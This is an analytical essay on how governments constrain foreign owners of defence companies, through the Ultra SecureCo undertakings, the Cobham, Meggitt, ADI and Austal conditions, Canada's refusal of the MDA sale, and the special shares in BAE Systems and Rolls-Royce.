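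The government director's main duty is to the SecureCo. The director must also try to make sure that the company can perform its sensitive contracts and meet its security requirements, with full regard to national security, but only within that main duty. If the director's duties to the company and to a department conflict, the duty to the company takes priority, except on confidentiality.

The order of these duties would matter if a SecureCo were losing money on a product that the navy needed. The Ministry of Defence might want production to continue whatever the losses, but the government director could not vote for that if it would ruin the SecureCo. The strategic objectives that the government drafted for the company's articles may reduce such conflicts, because section 172 of the Companies Act requires directors to pursue any purposes their company has beyond benefiting its shareholders.

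The government director must disclose conflicts of interest to the board. If a conflict arises, a majority of the outside directors, acting reasonably, can suspend the director's access to information on that matter, exclude the director from the quorum, or have the director leave that part of the meeting. None of these steps expressly removes the director's vote, so a government director who had to leave the room could probably still withhold approval, even without having seen the papers.

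The SecureCo's board can dismiss the government director immediately for gross misconduct, dishonesty, serious or repeated breaches of their service contract, or conduct likely to bring the company into disrepute. It can also ask the departments to replace the director on other grounds. They must consider the request in good faith, but must first find a successor with Developed Vetting. Either way, a department chooses the next director. Cobham would gain little from a vacancy, because the board cannot approve reserved matters without the government director.

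### The vote on reserved matters

Reserved matters are decisions that need special approval. They include changes to the SecureCo's security plans, policies or budget, cuts to its security operations, and, under a catch-all category, any other decision, such as closing a workshop. In each case, the decision must be reasonably likely to materially harm the SecureCo's sensitive work, or to materially affect national security or the SecureCo's ability to meet its strategic objectives.

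For these votes only, the government director counts as an outside director. Approval needs more than half of the votes of the outside directors, including the government director, who must vote in favour. On a board with four outside directors, one government director and two inside directors, the voting group has five members, so the government director and two outside directors are enough for approval.

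That approval is in addition to the board's ordinary vote, which needs four of the seven directors. The table assumes that every director attends and has one vote.

| Supporters | Special vote | Ordinary vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government director and three outside directors | 4 of 5 | 4–3 | Passes |
| Government director, two outside directors and both inside directors | 3 of 5 | 5–2 | Passes |
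| Government director and two outside directors | 3 of 5 | 3–4 | Fails the ordinary vote |
| Government director, one outside director and both inside directors | 2 of 5 | 4–3 | Fails the special vote |
| All four outside directors and both inside directors | 4 of 5, but without the government director | 6–1 | Fails the special vote |

A reserved matter passes only if the government director, at least two outside directors and one other director, inside or outside, vote for it. The government director can therefore block a reserved matter alone, as can any three outside directors, but the government director cannot, for example, increase security spending without support from three other directors. The inside directors cannot block a matter if the other five directors agree, but their votes are decisive when the government director is in favour and the outside directors split evenly.

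The veto fills a gap in the 50% rule. In the earlier radar example, the foreign parent could close a test site by replacing the British directors who opposed the closure. If Cobham replaced all four outside directors of a SecureCo with people who shared its views, the government director could still block a similar closure. Cobham probably could not avoid the veto through a shareholder resolution either, because the restriction applies to the SecureCo as well as to its board.

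If a decision is not reserved, the two inside directors and two outside directors can pass it by four votes to three, over the government director's objection. The undertakings do not specify who decides whether a decision is reserved. Closing the only workshop that repairs a submarine part clearly is, but a five-year hiring freeze is harder to classify, because each year's decision might do no material harm on its own.

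The veto also covers only a SecureCo's own actions. Cobham could sell all of a SecureCo's shares or refuse to lend it money without its board's approval.

### Keeping secrets from the owner and from American export rules

Each SecureCo must have a security committee made up only of outside directors. The committee is responsible for protecting the sensitive contracts and assets, and for ensuring that each site's security controller has enough support. Its members promise in writing not to tell the inside directors what they discuss in confidence. The government director counts as an outside director only for reserved matters, so the wording seems to keep this director off the committee too. The members' promise, though, does not stop them from briefing the government director.

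The SecureCo's staff answer to its board, or to a managing director whom the board appoints. The managing director must hold only British nationality and have Developed Vetting clearance. People on the sensitive projects must be British citizens with the clearance that departments require. The undertakings require these people to work "exclusively" on certain contracts, but those include any contract of Ultra's British group. An engineer could therefore split a day between a sensitive project and ordinary work for Ultra.

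American ownership also creates a risk under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military equipment and technical data. If an American engineer contributes controlled data to a British design, Britain may need the US government's permission to sell the product or share it with another country. This could happen unintentionally, because private equity firms often encourage the companies they own to work together.

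Cobham, Ultra and the SecureCos therefore need written approval before directly doing anything they would expect to bring a sensitive asset under ITAR. Each SecureCo must keep a control plan and give it to all staff who work on these assets. The companies are not in breach if the American government widens its rules, but they must agree a response with the departments.

The government's notice describes this as an obligation on Advent, but the undertakings bind only the British companies Cobham and Ultra, and then the SecureCos. Advent, their American owner, did not sign the undertakings. This may make little difference in practice, because Advent has to work through its British companies, but it would matter if officials needed to act against Advent itself.

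### Access, forced sale and knowledge transfer

A department that has contracts with a SecureCo can act against Cobham's ownership in any of three situations:

- A sensitive contract expires, or ends because the company failed to perform it.
- The companies materially breach the rules on SecureCos.
- The department reasonably considers that Cobham's or Advent's continued control is likely to do material harm to national security.

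The last of these does not require misconduct by the owner. It might be enough, for instance, for Advent to bring in an investor whom the government distrusted. The department must give written reasons, as far as the law allows.

The department then has three remedies, and can combine them. It can demand access to the sensitive assets, including source code, designs and trade secrets, so that support for the equipment continues. It can make the owner sell just the sensitive assets or the whole SecureCo as a company able to run by itself. The buyer can be an independent company or anyone the department names, including the department itself. The department can also make the companies train officials or the new owner to do the work, at the companies' expense.

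Each remedy makes the others more useful. A navy that took over a sonar workshop without its designs could do little with it, and the designs are little use without people who can apply them. Training people takes time, though, and experienced engineers might leave once they heard about the sale.

The UK government called these powers "similar to a 'special share'". Unlike a special share, they come from promises tied to a particular owner and end when Advent gives up control.

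The main practical problem is the price. A forced sale takes place at fair market value, which the two sides must determine reasonably, but the undertakings do not provide for an independent valuer or set a fixed deadline for the sale. An owner could therefore delay the sale by disputing the price, although the department could use its right of access in the meantime. The department might also need a large sum at short notice if it wanted to buy the company itself.

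### Where the undertakings could fail

Clause 1.6 weakens the several promises that require Cobham and Ultra to "procure" an outcome, including that Ultra's British companies keep enough capability to meet their contracts. These promises do not oblige the companies to do anything materially harmful to their own interests or to bear disproportionate costs. The promises to "ensure" an outcome, such as the rules on who sits on the boards, have no such limit.

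The forced-sale clause also uses the word "procure", so an owner could argue that it need not complete a sale that would seriously harm it. A court might well reject this argument, because accepting it would make the remedy almost worthless, but a lawsuit would still take time.

If the companies report a breach and fix it within two months, it does not count as a breach, though the departments can still use the three remedies during that time. To find breaches that the companies do not report, the departments can inspect sites unannounced, read the SecureCo's records and audit its sensitive assets once a year, or more often if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A security controller must also certify compliance every year.

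Funding is a more serious weakness. A SecureCo's board must assess what the company needs for staff, research and buildings, but the main text does not directly oblige Cobham to provide it. The text also does not specifically limit dividends or borrowing. The government director could veto a dividend that would leave the company unable to perform a sensitive contract, but cannot make Cobham invest in the next generation of equipment.

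The duty to maintain sensitive assets lasts only while a sensitive contract requires them. If the navy left a gap of several years between orders, the SecureCo could cut its specialist staff without breaching that duty. The departments could force a sale when the old contract expired, but they would have to act before the staff left.

There is no sign that Advent underfunded the businesses. In March 2024 the cyber division opened a centre in Maidenhead with space for 250 engineers, after a £30 million investment, according to Ultra I&C's *Ultra Intelligence & Communications celebrates opening of its new Cyber Centre* (2024). However, Ultra had proposed the centre before the takeover, and Cobham had promised to continue with it. Advent also invested about $170 million in Ultra Maritime, the naval business, over three years, according to Marine Technology News' *Cobham Ultra to Sell Ultra Maritime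 to Lockheed Martin* (2026). Neither figure shows how much went to the SecureCos, and both come from companies with an interest in making the investment look good.

A forced sale also depends on a SecureCo being able to survive without its parent. The undertakings do not require it to have its own payroll, computer systems or purchasing department. American officials, by contrast, expect a company under a proxy agreement to be able to run as an independent business. Endole's *Pmes I Limited* reports annual turnover of more than £54 million for Ultra PMES, which held the Rugeley site and later changed its name. But when Advent sold the business, another large group bought it, so it never had to operate independently.

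### The critics and the sale of the group

The takeover's critics worried about Advent's habits as an owner. Selinger notes that the firm had faced criticism for selling off Cobham's businesses. In reply, the government pointed to the undertakings, which it said reduced the security risks "to an acceptable level", and to a separate set of economic promises. The UK government's *Proposed acquisition of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc by Cobham Ultra Acquisitions Limited* lists the main ones:

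- keep an Ultra corporate headquarters in the UK
- raise spending on engineering research and development by at least 20% within three years
- increase British research and development staff by at least 15% and manufacturing staff by at least 10% over the same period
- at least double the number of apprentices

The government said these promises would "secure the future of Ultra", but the growth targets applied for only three years, and neither the promises nor the undertakings stopped Advent from breaking the company up. The undertakings required Cobham to tell the departments within five working days of deciding to start a sale, and to identify a potential buyer at least ten business days before that buyer could inspect the business.

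By late 2026, Advent had sold or agreed to sell much of the group.

| Business | Buyer | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra Nuclear | Curtiss-Wright | Government approval with one condition in December 2024 |
| Ultra PMES and three related businesses | ESCO Technologies | Agreed in July 2024 for about $550 million and later completed |
| Ultra Cyber | Airbus | Agreed in March 2026 |
| Ultra Mission Solutions | Booz Allen Hamilton | Agreed in June 2026 for $720 million |
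| Ultra Maritime | Lockheed Martin | Agreed in July 2026 for $3.45 billion and completed that October |

The financial-data site Simply Wall St gives the details of the ESCO deal, Janes gives those of the Booz Allen deal, and *Lockheed Martin completes acquisition of Ultra Maritime business* (Singsit, 2026) reports the completion of the Lockheed deal. The critics were right to expect a break-up. Advent responds that it improved the businesses first. According to Marine Technology News, Ultra Maritime's revenue grew by about 17% a year, and the $170 million investment was meant partly to shorten delivery times. Advent chose to make these commercial sales, so they did not test whether a department could force a sale.

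The undertakings stop applying to a business once Advent no longer controls it. But before completing the sale of any government contractor, Cobham must make the buyer agree to equivalent undertakings if a department wants them. The government had also promised that the strategic objectives in each SecureCo's articles would pass to any future owner, "locking that protection in".

Ultra PMES shows a limit to that promise. The company was almost certainly the maritime SecureCo. It held the sensitive Rugeley site and was formed in September 2022, within the three months allowed for the transfer. Companies House's *Ultra PMES Limited* shows that Hine, who chaired the cyber SecureCo, was a director from the first day. After buying the company's shares, ESCO moved its assets into another subsidiary, ESCO Maritime Solutions. A company's articles do not transfer with its assets, so the objectives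 would not automatically have applied to ESCO Maritime Solutions.

The minister instead imposed new conditions through the final order of February 2025. The order kept several of the undertakings' protections, including the government director and the possibility of a forced sale. Dechert finds that conditions under the 2021 Act generally resemble those of the earlier system. Unlike the Cobham undertakings, the order also binds the American parent company. But the UK Government notice does not mention a majority of outside directors or a veto on reserved matters, so it is unclear whether these remained after the sale.

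Ministers imposed different conditions on different parts of the group. When the American company Curtiss-Wright bought Ultra Nuclear, ministers required only that it keep a British facility able to continue supplying the country's defence programmes, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of a 100% shareholding in Ultra Nuclear Limited (UK)* (2024). The notice identifies a risk to supply but none to secrets, which may explain why ministers did not ask for a government director or a security committee.

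Airbus (2026) expected to complete its purchase of Ultra Cyber, which has more than 200 employees, in the second half of 2026 and to merge it into its own cyber operations. The undertakings will no longer cover Ultra Cyber once the sale is complete. To keep its director, veto and right to force a sale, the government will need equivalent undertakings from Airbus or a final order.

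## Other negotiated conditions, from Cobham and Meggitt to ADI and Austal

The Ultra undertakings were stricter than those in similar deals. Advent promised much less when it bought Cobham in 2019. The American engineering group Parker-Hannifin also promised less when it bought Meggitt, a British aerospace company, although ministers accepted its undertakings only 13 days after Ultra's. Neither deal created a SecureCo. In December 2025, the Australian Treasurer set conditions on a smaller investment, in which the South Korean group Hanwha planned to raise its stake in the shipbuilder Austal from 9.9% to 19.9%.

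The Cobham terms come from the accepted text, the UK government's *Anticipated acquisition by AI Convoy Bidco Limited of Cobham plc*, which is complete except for a withheld list of products and services. The detailed Meggitt terms come from the draft that ministers put out for consultation, the UK government's *Anticipated acquisition by Parker-Hannifin Corporation of Meggitt plc*. Nobody responded to that consultation, according to the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Anticipated acquisition of Meggitt plc by Parker-Hannifin Corporation*, so the accepted version is probably much the same. For Austal, the Treasurer published only a short summary, the Australian Treasury's *Foreign investment decision* (2025).

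| | Cobham, 2019 | Meggitt, 2022 | Austal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | British chair; no outside directors | No outside directors | "Stringent criteria" for any Hanwha nominee |
| Citizenship | At least half the directors British and resident in the UK | A majority British and resident in the UK | Not disclosed |
| Information | No sensitive government material for Advent without approval | No classified material for uncleared Parker officers | Limits on access and storage |
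| Supply | No withdrawal of listed services for five years | Listed capabilities stay in the UK | Not disclosed |
| Notice of resale | Within five business days | None | Not disclosed |
| Remedies | Inspections and official directions; no forced sale | Inspections and official directions; no forced sale | Not disclosed, apart from the penalties in the statute |

### Board seats and citizenship

The Cobham undertakings mostly repeat the ordinary 50% rule for cleared suppliers. They also require a British chair for Cobham's own board and enough security-cleared British directors to settle sensitive questions at board level.

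The Cobham conditions went further on advisory boards. An owner can set up a board whose members have no votes but still guide the managers and read their papers. At least half the members of any such board for Cobham's sensitive businesses had to be British and live in the UK. Members with access to sensitive material needed official approval to join and had to step aside from matters that might cause a conflict of interest.

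Parker had to give British residents a majority on Meggitt's board, so a board of eight needs at least five. If they vote together, they can pass a proposal without the chair's casting vote. But the requirement applies only while Meggitt does sensitive government work and holds a facility security clearance. If Meggitt gave up its last cleared site, Parker could appoint an entirely American board, even if Meggitt still made unclassified parts for British military aircraft.

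Neither set of undertakings requires directors to be independent of the owner or protects them from dismissal, nor does the 50% rule. In both deals, officials can also agree in writing to relax the nationality rule.

### What the owner can see

Cobham could not pass sensitive material to Advent, or send it outside the UK, without written approval. The undertakings define this material as government information, software and documents that Cobham received under its security arrangements. Read literally, the restriction does not cover Cobham's own accounts, forecasts or designs. A private equity firm needs the accounts and forecasts to value and sell a business, so the restriction did little to hinder Advent's commercial plans.

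Parker, by contrast, made aerospace components itself and was likely to work closely with Meggitt. The undertakings allow Parker's officers to use Meggitt's computer systems and take part in its daily operations. Officers without British security clearance can do both, but they must not have access to classified material.

As in the Ultra deal, American engineers could bring British products under ITAR, the American arms-export rules. The UK government's *Anticipated acquisition of Meggitt plc by Parker-Hannifin* (2022) lists this as one of three risks in the Meggitt deal, because it could limit Britain's freedom to use critical equipment.

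Parker therefore promised not to bring certain Meggitt capabilities under ITAR without the Ministry of Defence's approval, and to keep a control plan like the one in the Ultra deal. The protected capabilities support military platforms named in a secret appendix. They exclude products for platforms built by American prime contractors and products already under ITAR. The ministry can add later contracts only if Meggitt agrees to this in the contract itself.

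The Cobham undertakings have no ITAR clause, although Advent is also American. Officials may have seen less risk in an investment firm with no engineers of its own, or they may only later have learned to ask for the clause.

### Keeping supplies going

Advent's bidding company and Cobham promised that five British subsidiaries would keep the capability to meet their contracts. The subsidiaries would also continue to provide listed services as long as those services operated and the government wanted them. For five years, they could not give notice to withdraw a service unless they had a contractual right to do so for a reason other than convenience. Moving the work abroad needed written approval.

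Meggitt's undertakings require the company to honour existing contracts for the listed platforms. It must also keep its critical capabilities in the UK for as long as the Ministry of Defence wants to buy from them and negotiates reasonably. The second promise has no fixed end date, so it can outlast the current contracts. Neither promise obliges Parker to invest in new products.

The official summary, the UK government's *Update on the proposed acquisition of Meggitt plc by Parker-Hannifin Corporation* (2022), says Parker will warn the ministry in advance of any material change in Meggitt's ability to supply it, but the consultation draft has no express clause requiring this. The closest clause requires the companies to tell the ministry immediately if they cannot comply with the undertakings. Unless the accepted version added a clause, the ministry might hear of a problem only once Parker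 knew it could not comply. The Australian summary could also go further than the conditions themselves, and outsiders cannot check it against a fuller text.

### Notice of resale and the break-up of Cobham

Advent completed its £4 billion purchase of Cobham in January 2020, according to Advent International's *Advent completes £4 billion takeover of Cobham*. Private equity firms normally buy companies to sell them later, so ministers had good reason to ask for warning of a sale.

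Advent's bidding company had to notify the relevant department within five business days of the earliest of three events:

- a decision to start selling a business
- an offer that it intended to accept
- the release of confidential information to a potential buyer

It also had to identify potential buyers, and anyone who controlled them, before those buyers could examine the business in detail. These duties gave officials time to investigate a buyer, but no right to reject one. According to the text, the notice was meant to help ministers decide whether to use their powers under merger law. The UK government's *Government update on the proposed acquisition of Cobham PLC by Advent International* likewise says the minister already had the power to intervene in a future sale that raised security concerns.

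Advent began selling parts of Cobham within months. The undertakings refer to advisory boards for three business areas: aviation services in the UK, mission systems, and communications and connectivity. The first three sales seem to match these areas. The prices in the table come from FlightGlobal, and the last column is based on the date the National Security and Investment Act 2021 came into force.

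| Business | Buyer | Date | Price | Could the 2021 Act reach the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Services UK | Draken International | Completed September 2020 | $240 million | No |
| Aerospace Connectivity | TransDigm | Completed January 2021 | $947 million | Yes |
| Mission Systems | Eaton | Agreed early 2021 | $2.85 billion | Yes |

Janes dates the Draken sale to 25 September 2020, seven weeks too early for ministers to review it under the 2021 Act. The TransDigm sale closed on 5 January 2021, according to Weil, a law firm that advised Cobham. Ministers could in principle have called in that sale and Eaton's once the Act took effect in January 2022, but by then the new owners would have had months to combine the businesses with their own.

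The notice terms alone could not have prevented any of the three sales. A minister would have had to intervene under merger law, and there is little sign that any minister wanted to. When Eaton agreed to buy Mission Systems, a government spokesperson told Air Force Technology only that officials were aware of the sale and in regular contact with Cobham. Officials may have decided that the buyers were acceptable. All three buyers were American or had their headquarters in the United States, and an industrial owner such as Eaton might plan to keep a business for longer than Advent would.

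The bigger weakness was that the undertakings on each business lapsed when Advent sold it. The five-year promise not to withdraw services therefore lasted only eight months at Aviation Services UK. The companies Draken bought still had to perform their existing contracts, but Advent did not have to make Draken accept the other promises. Advent's undertakings for Ultra, by contrast, require a buyer to agree to equivalent terms if a department asks.

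By July 2023, Advent had raised $6.1 billion from selling eight Cobham businesses, including two in Australia, and Thales was in exclusive talks to buy another for about $1.1 billion. Sky News' *Cobham break-up nears end with Ultra warfare simulation arm sale* (2025) reports that members of Cobham's founding family, politicians and commentators opposed the break-up.

Of the 27 responses to the 2019 consultation before the takeover, 12 opposed the undertakings and five supported them, according to the UK government's *Anticipated acquisition of Cobham plc by AI Convoy Bidco Ltd*. Ministers made no substantive changes to the undertakings. They pointed to separate economic promises on jobs, research spending, the Cobham name and British headquarters for its businesses, which they said would "secure the future of Cobham".

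Advent's holding company says it has kept all its promises to regulators in Britain, France and Australia. It reports spending $118 million on research and development in 2021 and 2022, more than it had promised the British government. None of the promises barred Advent from breaking up the group.

The Meggitt draft has no notice clause. Parker was buying a business to combine with its own, so a quick resale was less likely. That probably explains the omission better than the 2021 Act does. The Act, with its mandatory notifications, was already in force, but ministers still kept a notice clause in the Ultra undertakings the same month.

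### Inspections and remedies

The remedies in the two British deals are similar. Officials can inspect sites unannounced and take away improperly stored material. A security controller must certify compliance every year. If the companies break a promise, they must tell officials immediately, explain the failure within two months and do their best to fix it. They must also follow written directions from the competition authority.

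These inspection rights cover secrets much better than supply. They apply to premises that handle sensitive or classified material, so an inspector could not use them to check whether Meggitt was running down an unclassified production line. Officials can ask both companies for information about compliance, but on supply they largely rely on what the companies tell them.

The security controllers also differ. Cobham's had to be independent and have expertise in aerospace quality standards, but did not need a seat on the board. Meggitt's must be a director, which brings more authority. Neither text protects the controller from removal, and Parker, as Meggitt's sole shareholder, can dismiss its directors.

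Meggitt's undertakings are stronger than Cobham's in one respect. Parker, Meggitt's American parent, is a party to them and accepts the jurisdiction of the English courts, whereas Advent itself did not sign the Cobham undertakings. A minister would therefore have a more direct case against Parker than against Advent.

Neither text lets the government force a sale over a security problem. In the Meggitt deal, ministers did require Parker to sell its own aircraft wheels and brakes division, including a factory in Ohio, to a buyer the minister approved, but this was to protect competition. The two problems called for different treatment because the overlap between Parker's and Meggitt's products would reduce competition as soon as the deal closed, whereas the security risks depended on what Parker did later. But if Parker did later put supplies at risk, ministers would have no contractual right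 to make it sell Meggitt.

### Thales's purchase of the rest of ADI

In 2006 Thales bought the half of the Australian defence manufacturer ADI that it did not already own, which made ADI fully foreign-owned. ADI had once belonged to the Australian state, and its work included making ammunition and repairing warships. The Treasurer approved the purchase subject to conditions, but their full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot reliably compare them with the British undertakings on board seats, citizenship, information, supply, resale or remedies.

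Until the purchase, Thales needed the cooperation of Transfield, the Australian company that owned the other half of ADI, on major decisions. Afterwards, Thales could make them alone unless the government's conditions prevented it.

The business is now part of Thales Australia, whose non-executive chair once ran the country's domestic security service. The government may have required that appointment, or the company may have decided on it independently. The 2006 conditions may still matter, because the Treasurer's newer powers to review completed investments do not cover investments from that year.

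### Hanwha's minority stake in Austal

In 2024, the shipbuilder Austal rejected Hanwha's offer to buy the whole company because it doubted that Australian and American regulators would approve, and Hanwha withdrew. In March 2025, Hanwha's *Notice of initial substantial holder in relation to Austal Limited (ASB)* (2025) disclosed that Hanwha had bought 9.9% of the shares and held a separate economic interest.

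That interest was a cash-settled total return swap over another 9.9%. Under such a contract, a bank pays the investor any gain on a number of shares and the investor pays the bank any loss, so the investor is exposed to the share price as an owner would be but gets no votes.

The two companies also disagreed about what the American authorities had allowed. In June, Austal (2025) reported Hanwha's claim that the US committee on foreign investment had approved a holding of up to 100%. After informal enquiries, Austal understood that the approval was different.

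Austal had resisted a larger Hanwha stake partly because it feared Hanwha's influence on its board and leaks of intellectual property, according to EX2's *Hanwha wins Australian government approval to increase its stake in Austal*. Hanwha's shipbuilding arm had also bid to supply Australia's new frigates and lost to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, whose design the government wants Austal to build at its yard in Western Australia. A Hanwha director on Austal's board might therefore see Mitsubishi's plans as well as Australian secrets.

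On 12 December 2025 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, accepted the Foreign Investment Review Board's advice not to object to the larger stake. The published conditions were:

- Hanwha may not raise its holding above 19.9%.
- It has limited access to sensitive information.
- Sensitive information is subject to limits on storage.
- Anyone it nominates to Austal's board must meet "stringent criteria".

The summary does not define sensitive information, specify where Hanwha can store it, or list the criteria for a nominee, such as citizenship, a security clearance or independence from Hanwha.

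Smith's *Austal and Hanwha*, in The Nightly, reported that the government had not told Austal either what conditions it had placed on Hanwha, Austal's own shareholder. When Austal (2025) informed investors of the decision, it could only repeat the Treasurer's description. Confidentiality may protect Hanwha's commercial interests, but it makes the conditions harder to enforce. Without knowing the rules, Austal's managers might give a Hanwha nominee a document that the nominee should not have. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on Hanwha's own care in keeping its promise of full compliance, and on officials who are not in the boardroom.

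### Why a minority stake needs different tools

With 19.9% of Austal's shares, Hanwha needs other shareholders' support to replace the board, and it cannot order managers to close a yard. A promise from Hanwha alone to keep production in Australia would therefore make little sense, because Austal's directors make those decisions. The risks come from what Hanwha can learn, how it can influence the board and whether it can gradually gain control.

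Hanwha's 19.9% stake still gives it more than 19.9% of the votes cast, because many shareholders in a listed company do not vote. If 60% of Austal's shares were voted, Hanwha would hold about a third of the votes. Some decisions, including changes to the company's constitution, require 75% of the votes cast, so Hanwha could block them alone if turnout were below 79.6%. With 9.9%, it would need turnout below 39.6%, so the larger stake makes a veto much more likely.

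A shareholder of this size can also obstruct a rival buyer. In Australia, a bidder generally needs 90% of the shares to force the remaining shareholders to sell. Hanwha could therefore stop another company, even one the government preferred, from taking full ownership through an ordinary takeover bid. None of the published conditions addresses this power.

The 19.9% cap guards against an investor gaining control gradually. Australian takeover law normally requires an investor to make a formal bid before exceeding 20%, but one that has held at least 19% for six months can usually add three percentage points every six months without a bid. These increases could still need the Treasurer's approval. The cap makes the limit clear in advance, but the summary does not mention the swap, and it is unclear whether a larger economic interest without votes would breach the conditions.

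The rules on nominees matter because directors see papers that ordinary shareholders do not. Mathers reports that Hanwha planned to talk to Austal about a board seat. The Australian summary includes restrictions on Hanwha's own nominee, but no requirement to add an outside director like the one in an American security control agreement.

The Australian government also has rights in Austal's Australian shipbuilding subsidiary that are separate from the conditions on Hanwha's investment. The Treasurer described those conditions as an addition to existing safeguards there. A government that already has rights against a company has less need to extract supply promises from a minority shareholder.

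### Hanwha's 2026 bid for Austal USA

*The US Sequel* (Blenkin 2026) reports that in August 2026 Hanwha's American subsidiary made a preliminary, non-binding offer of between $1.05 billion and $1.2 billion for Austal USA, which builds ships for the US Navy in Alabama. Austal's board thought the offer deserved further evaluation and allowed Hanwha to examine the business. The offer excluded Austal's Australasian operations and listed shares, so it would not raise Hanwha's stake in the parent company.

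Hanwha could therefore own all of the American shipyard while remaining a minority shareholder in the Australian company that sold it. According to *Hanwha launches US$1.2 billion bid for Austal USA* (Newton, 2026), the deal would need American foreign-investment approval and a DCSA review. Full ownership would raise questions about board control and continued supply that the publicly known conditions on Hanwha's Australian stake do not cover.

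The bid could also test those conditions. A Hanwha nominee on Austal's board would have a conflict of interest when the directors discussed the sale price, but Austal could exclude the nominee from those discussions under ordinary company rules. Security would be harder to protect, because a buyer usually wants technical and financial details before it commits, and the American and Australian yards may share some designs or systems. The Treasurer's summary does not specify whether the limits on sensitive information cover Austal's files in Alabama.

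### When Canada refused a sale

Canada appears to have no defence or space case with published terms as detailed as the British ones, and its best-known case ended in a refusal. In January 2008 the Canadian company MacDonald, Dettwiler and Associates agreed to sell its space business to the American defence company Alliant Techsystems (ATK) for C$1.325 billion. The business made robotic arms for spacecraft and owned Radarsat-2, a radar satellite that the Canadian government had largely paid for and planned to use to monitor the Arctic.

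In April the Industry Minister, Jim Prentice, told ATK he was not satisfied that the sale would be of net benefit to Canada. The Investment Canada Act had no separate national security test until 2009. ATK had 30 days to make further arguments and offer undertakings, but Prentice confirmed the refusal in May. It was the first time a minister had blocked a foreign takeover under the 1985 Act.

Radarsat-2 shows why a buyer's promises may not be enough. ATK could have promised Canada priority access to the satellite's images, but it could not have guaranteed that the US government would never restrict them. The Meggitt undertakings have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because Parker's promise on ITAR cannot stop the US government from widening the rules.

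## Special shares held by the state

A special share, or golden share, writes the state's rights into a company's constitution, where they stay in force whoever buys the ordinary shares, whereas undertakings and final orders bind a particular buyer after a particular deal. The British government holds special shares in BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company, and Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for the navy's submarines. Both date from the privatisations of the 1980s. In 2025 the Australian government negotiated a special share in part of the shipbuilder Austal.

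### How one share can bind a company

A company's articles of association are its internal rules. Shareholders can normally rewrite them with 75% of the votes cast. But if a company has several classes of share, it generally needs the consent of a class's holders to change that class's rights. The state uses this rule by holding the only share in a separate class.

Under BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025), only the Secretary of State for Business and Trade, a successor or a nominee can hold the special share, which has a face value of £1. Article 11 lists other articles, including those on foreign shareholdings and directors' nationality, and treats any change to them as a change to the rights of the special share. Such a change therefore needs the minister's written consent, even if every other shareholder votes for it. Article 11 is itself on the list, so shareholders cannot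 avoid the restriction by deleting the list first.

The share gives the minister few other powers. The minister can attend shareholders' meetings, and can speak when the protected articles are under discussion, but cannot vote. The share pays no dividend, and the minister can give it up at any time by asking the company to redeem it for £1.

With the minister's approval, the directors can also make regulations that suspend or modify the protected articles. A minister could use this power to admit a foreign investor that BAE wanted, and could presumably ask for undertakings in return.

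### The terms at BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce

Rolls-Royce's *2025 annual report* gives the company's current rules on foreign holdings and disposals. The table entries marked 2022 come from the company's *Articles of Association* (2022), which shareholders replaced in May 2024, so those details may have changed.

| | BAE Systems | Rolls-Royce |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign holdings | No foreign investor may have more than 15% of the votes | 15% limit for each foreign investor |
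| Board | A majority of directors must be British | At least half must be British (2022) |
| Chief executive | Must be British | Must be a British, American or EU citizen (2022) |
| Chair | Must be British if an executive | Must be British if the chief executive is not (2022) |
| Sale of assets | No consent needed | Consent needed to sell all or a material part of the nuclear propulsion business or of the group |
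| Voluntary winding-up | No consent needed | Consent needed (2022) |

BAE's directors enforce the limit on foreign holdings. If they believe a foreign investor has gone above 15%, they must order it to sell the excess within 21 days, or longer if they think that reasonable. The shares covered by the order lose their voting rights immediately. If the investor does not sell, the company sells the shares at the best price it can reasonably get and gives the investor the proceeds. The directors do not have to give reasons, and the articles bar any challenge to their decision.

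A foreign investor cannot easily avoid the limit by buying through a British company. BAE treats a British company as foreign if foreigners fill at least a third of its board seats or hold more than 30% of its votes. Rolls-Royce's 2022 articles were looser, because a company had to meet both tests to count as foreign.

The 15% limit applies to each foreign investor separately, so seven unconnected foreign investors could together own all of BAE. If they agreed on how to vote, though, BAE's articles would count their shares together. *Australia's use of sovereign shareholding in strategic defence* (Moriarty, Bruce and Halstead, 2025) describes the rule as reserving at least 15% of the votes for British holders, but the articles reserve none.

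Until 2002, both companies also capped the combined holdings of all foreigners at 49.5%. The government then kept its special shares but accepted much weaker terms. It agreed to drop the cap, according to announcements by BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. It also let BAE appoint foreign executive directors other than the chief executive and any executive chair, and gave up its own right to appoint a director to BAE's board.

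Rolls-Royce's rule on disposals depends on what counts as a "material part" of a business. Under the 2022 articles, a part was material if it made up at least 25% of the business's net assets or its average profits over three years, or if it sold for at least 25% of the value of those net assets. If the nuclear business had net assets of £400 million, Rolls-Royce would have needed consent to sell a factory for £100 million, but not for £90 million, as long as the factory also accounted for less than a quarter of the net assets and average profits. Connected sales counted together, so the company could not avoid the rule by splitting a large sale into smaller ones.

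This test measures financial value, which can be a poor guide to military importance. A small workshop might be the only one able to make a vital reactor part, yet fall well below the 25% threshold.

The 2022 articles also required Rolls-Royce, if its chief executive was foreign, to set up a committee of British directors with security clearances to consider sensitive British matters, and to have a British citizen run the nuclear business. These requirements resemble the rules that insulate a firm from a foreign owner, but they restrict an executive.

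### Why the British shares do little about an existing foreign owner

The UK government's special shares in BAE and Rolls-Royce mainly stop a foreign investor from gaining control. They would be much less useful against an owner that already has control.

If the government acquired a BAE-style share in Thales UK, the French parent would immediately be far above the 15% limit, so ministers would have to force a sale or waive the limit. If they waived it, the other rules would still require a British chief executive and a British majority on the board, but the parent could choose and replace those people, as it can under the 50% rule for cleared suppliers. Ministers would have no right to see the company's budgets and no veto over the closure of its sonar works. A rule on disposals like Rolls-Royce's would let them block a sale of the business, but a parent that wanted to leave could still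 gradually reduce its operations.

The right to have a government director on BAE's board, which ministers gave up in 2002, would help more in this situation, because such a director can see a plan before the board approves it. Ministers insisted on government directors 20 years later at Ultra's secure subsidiaries.

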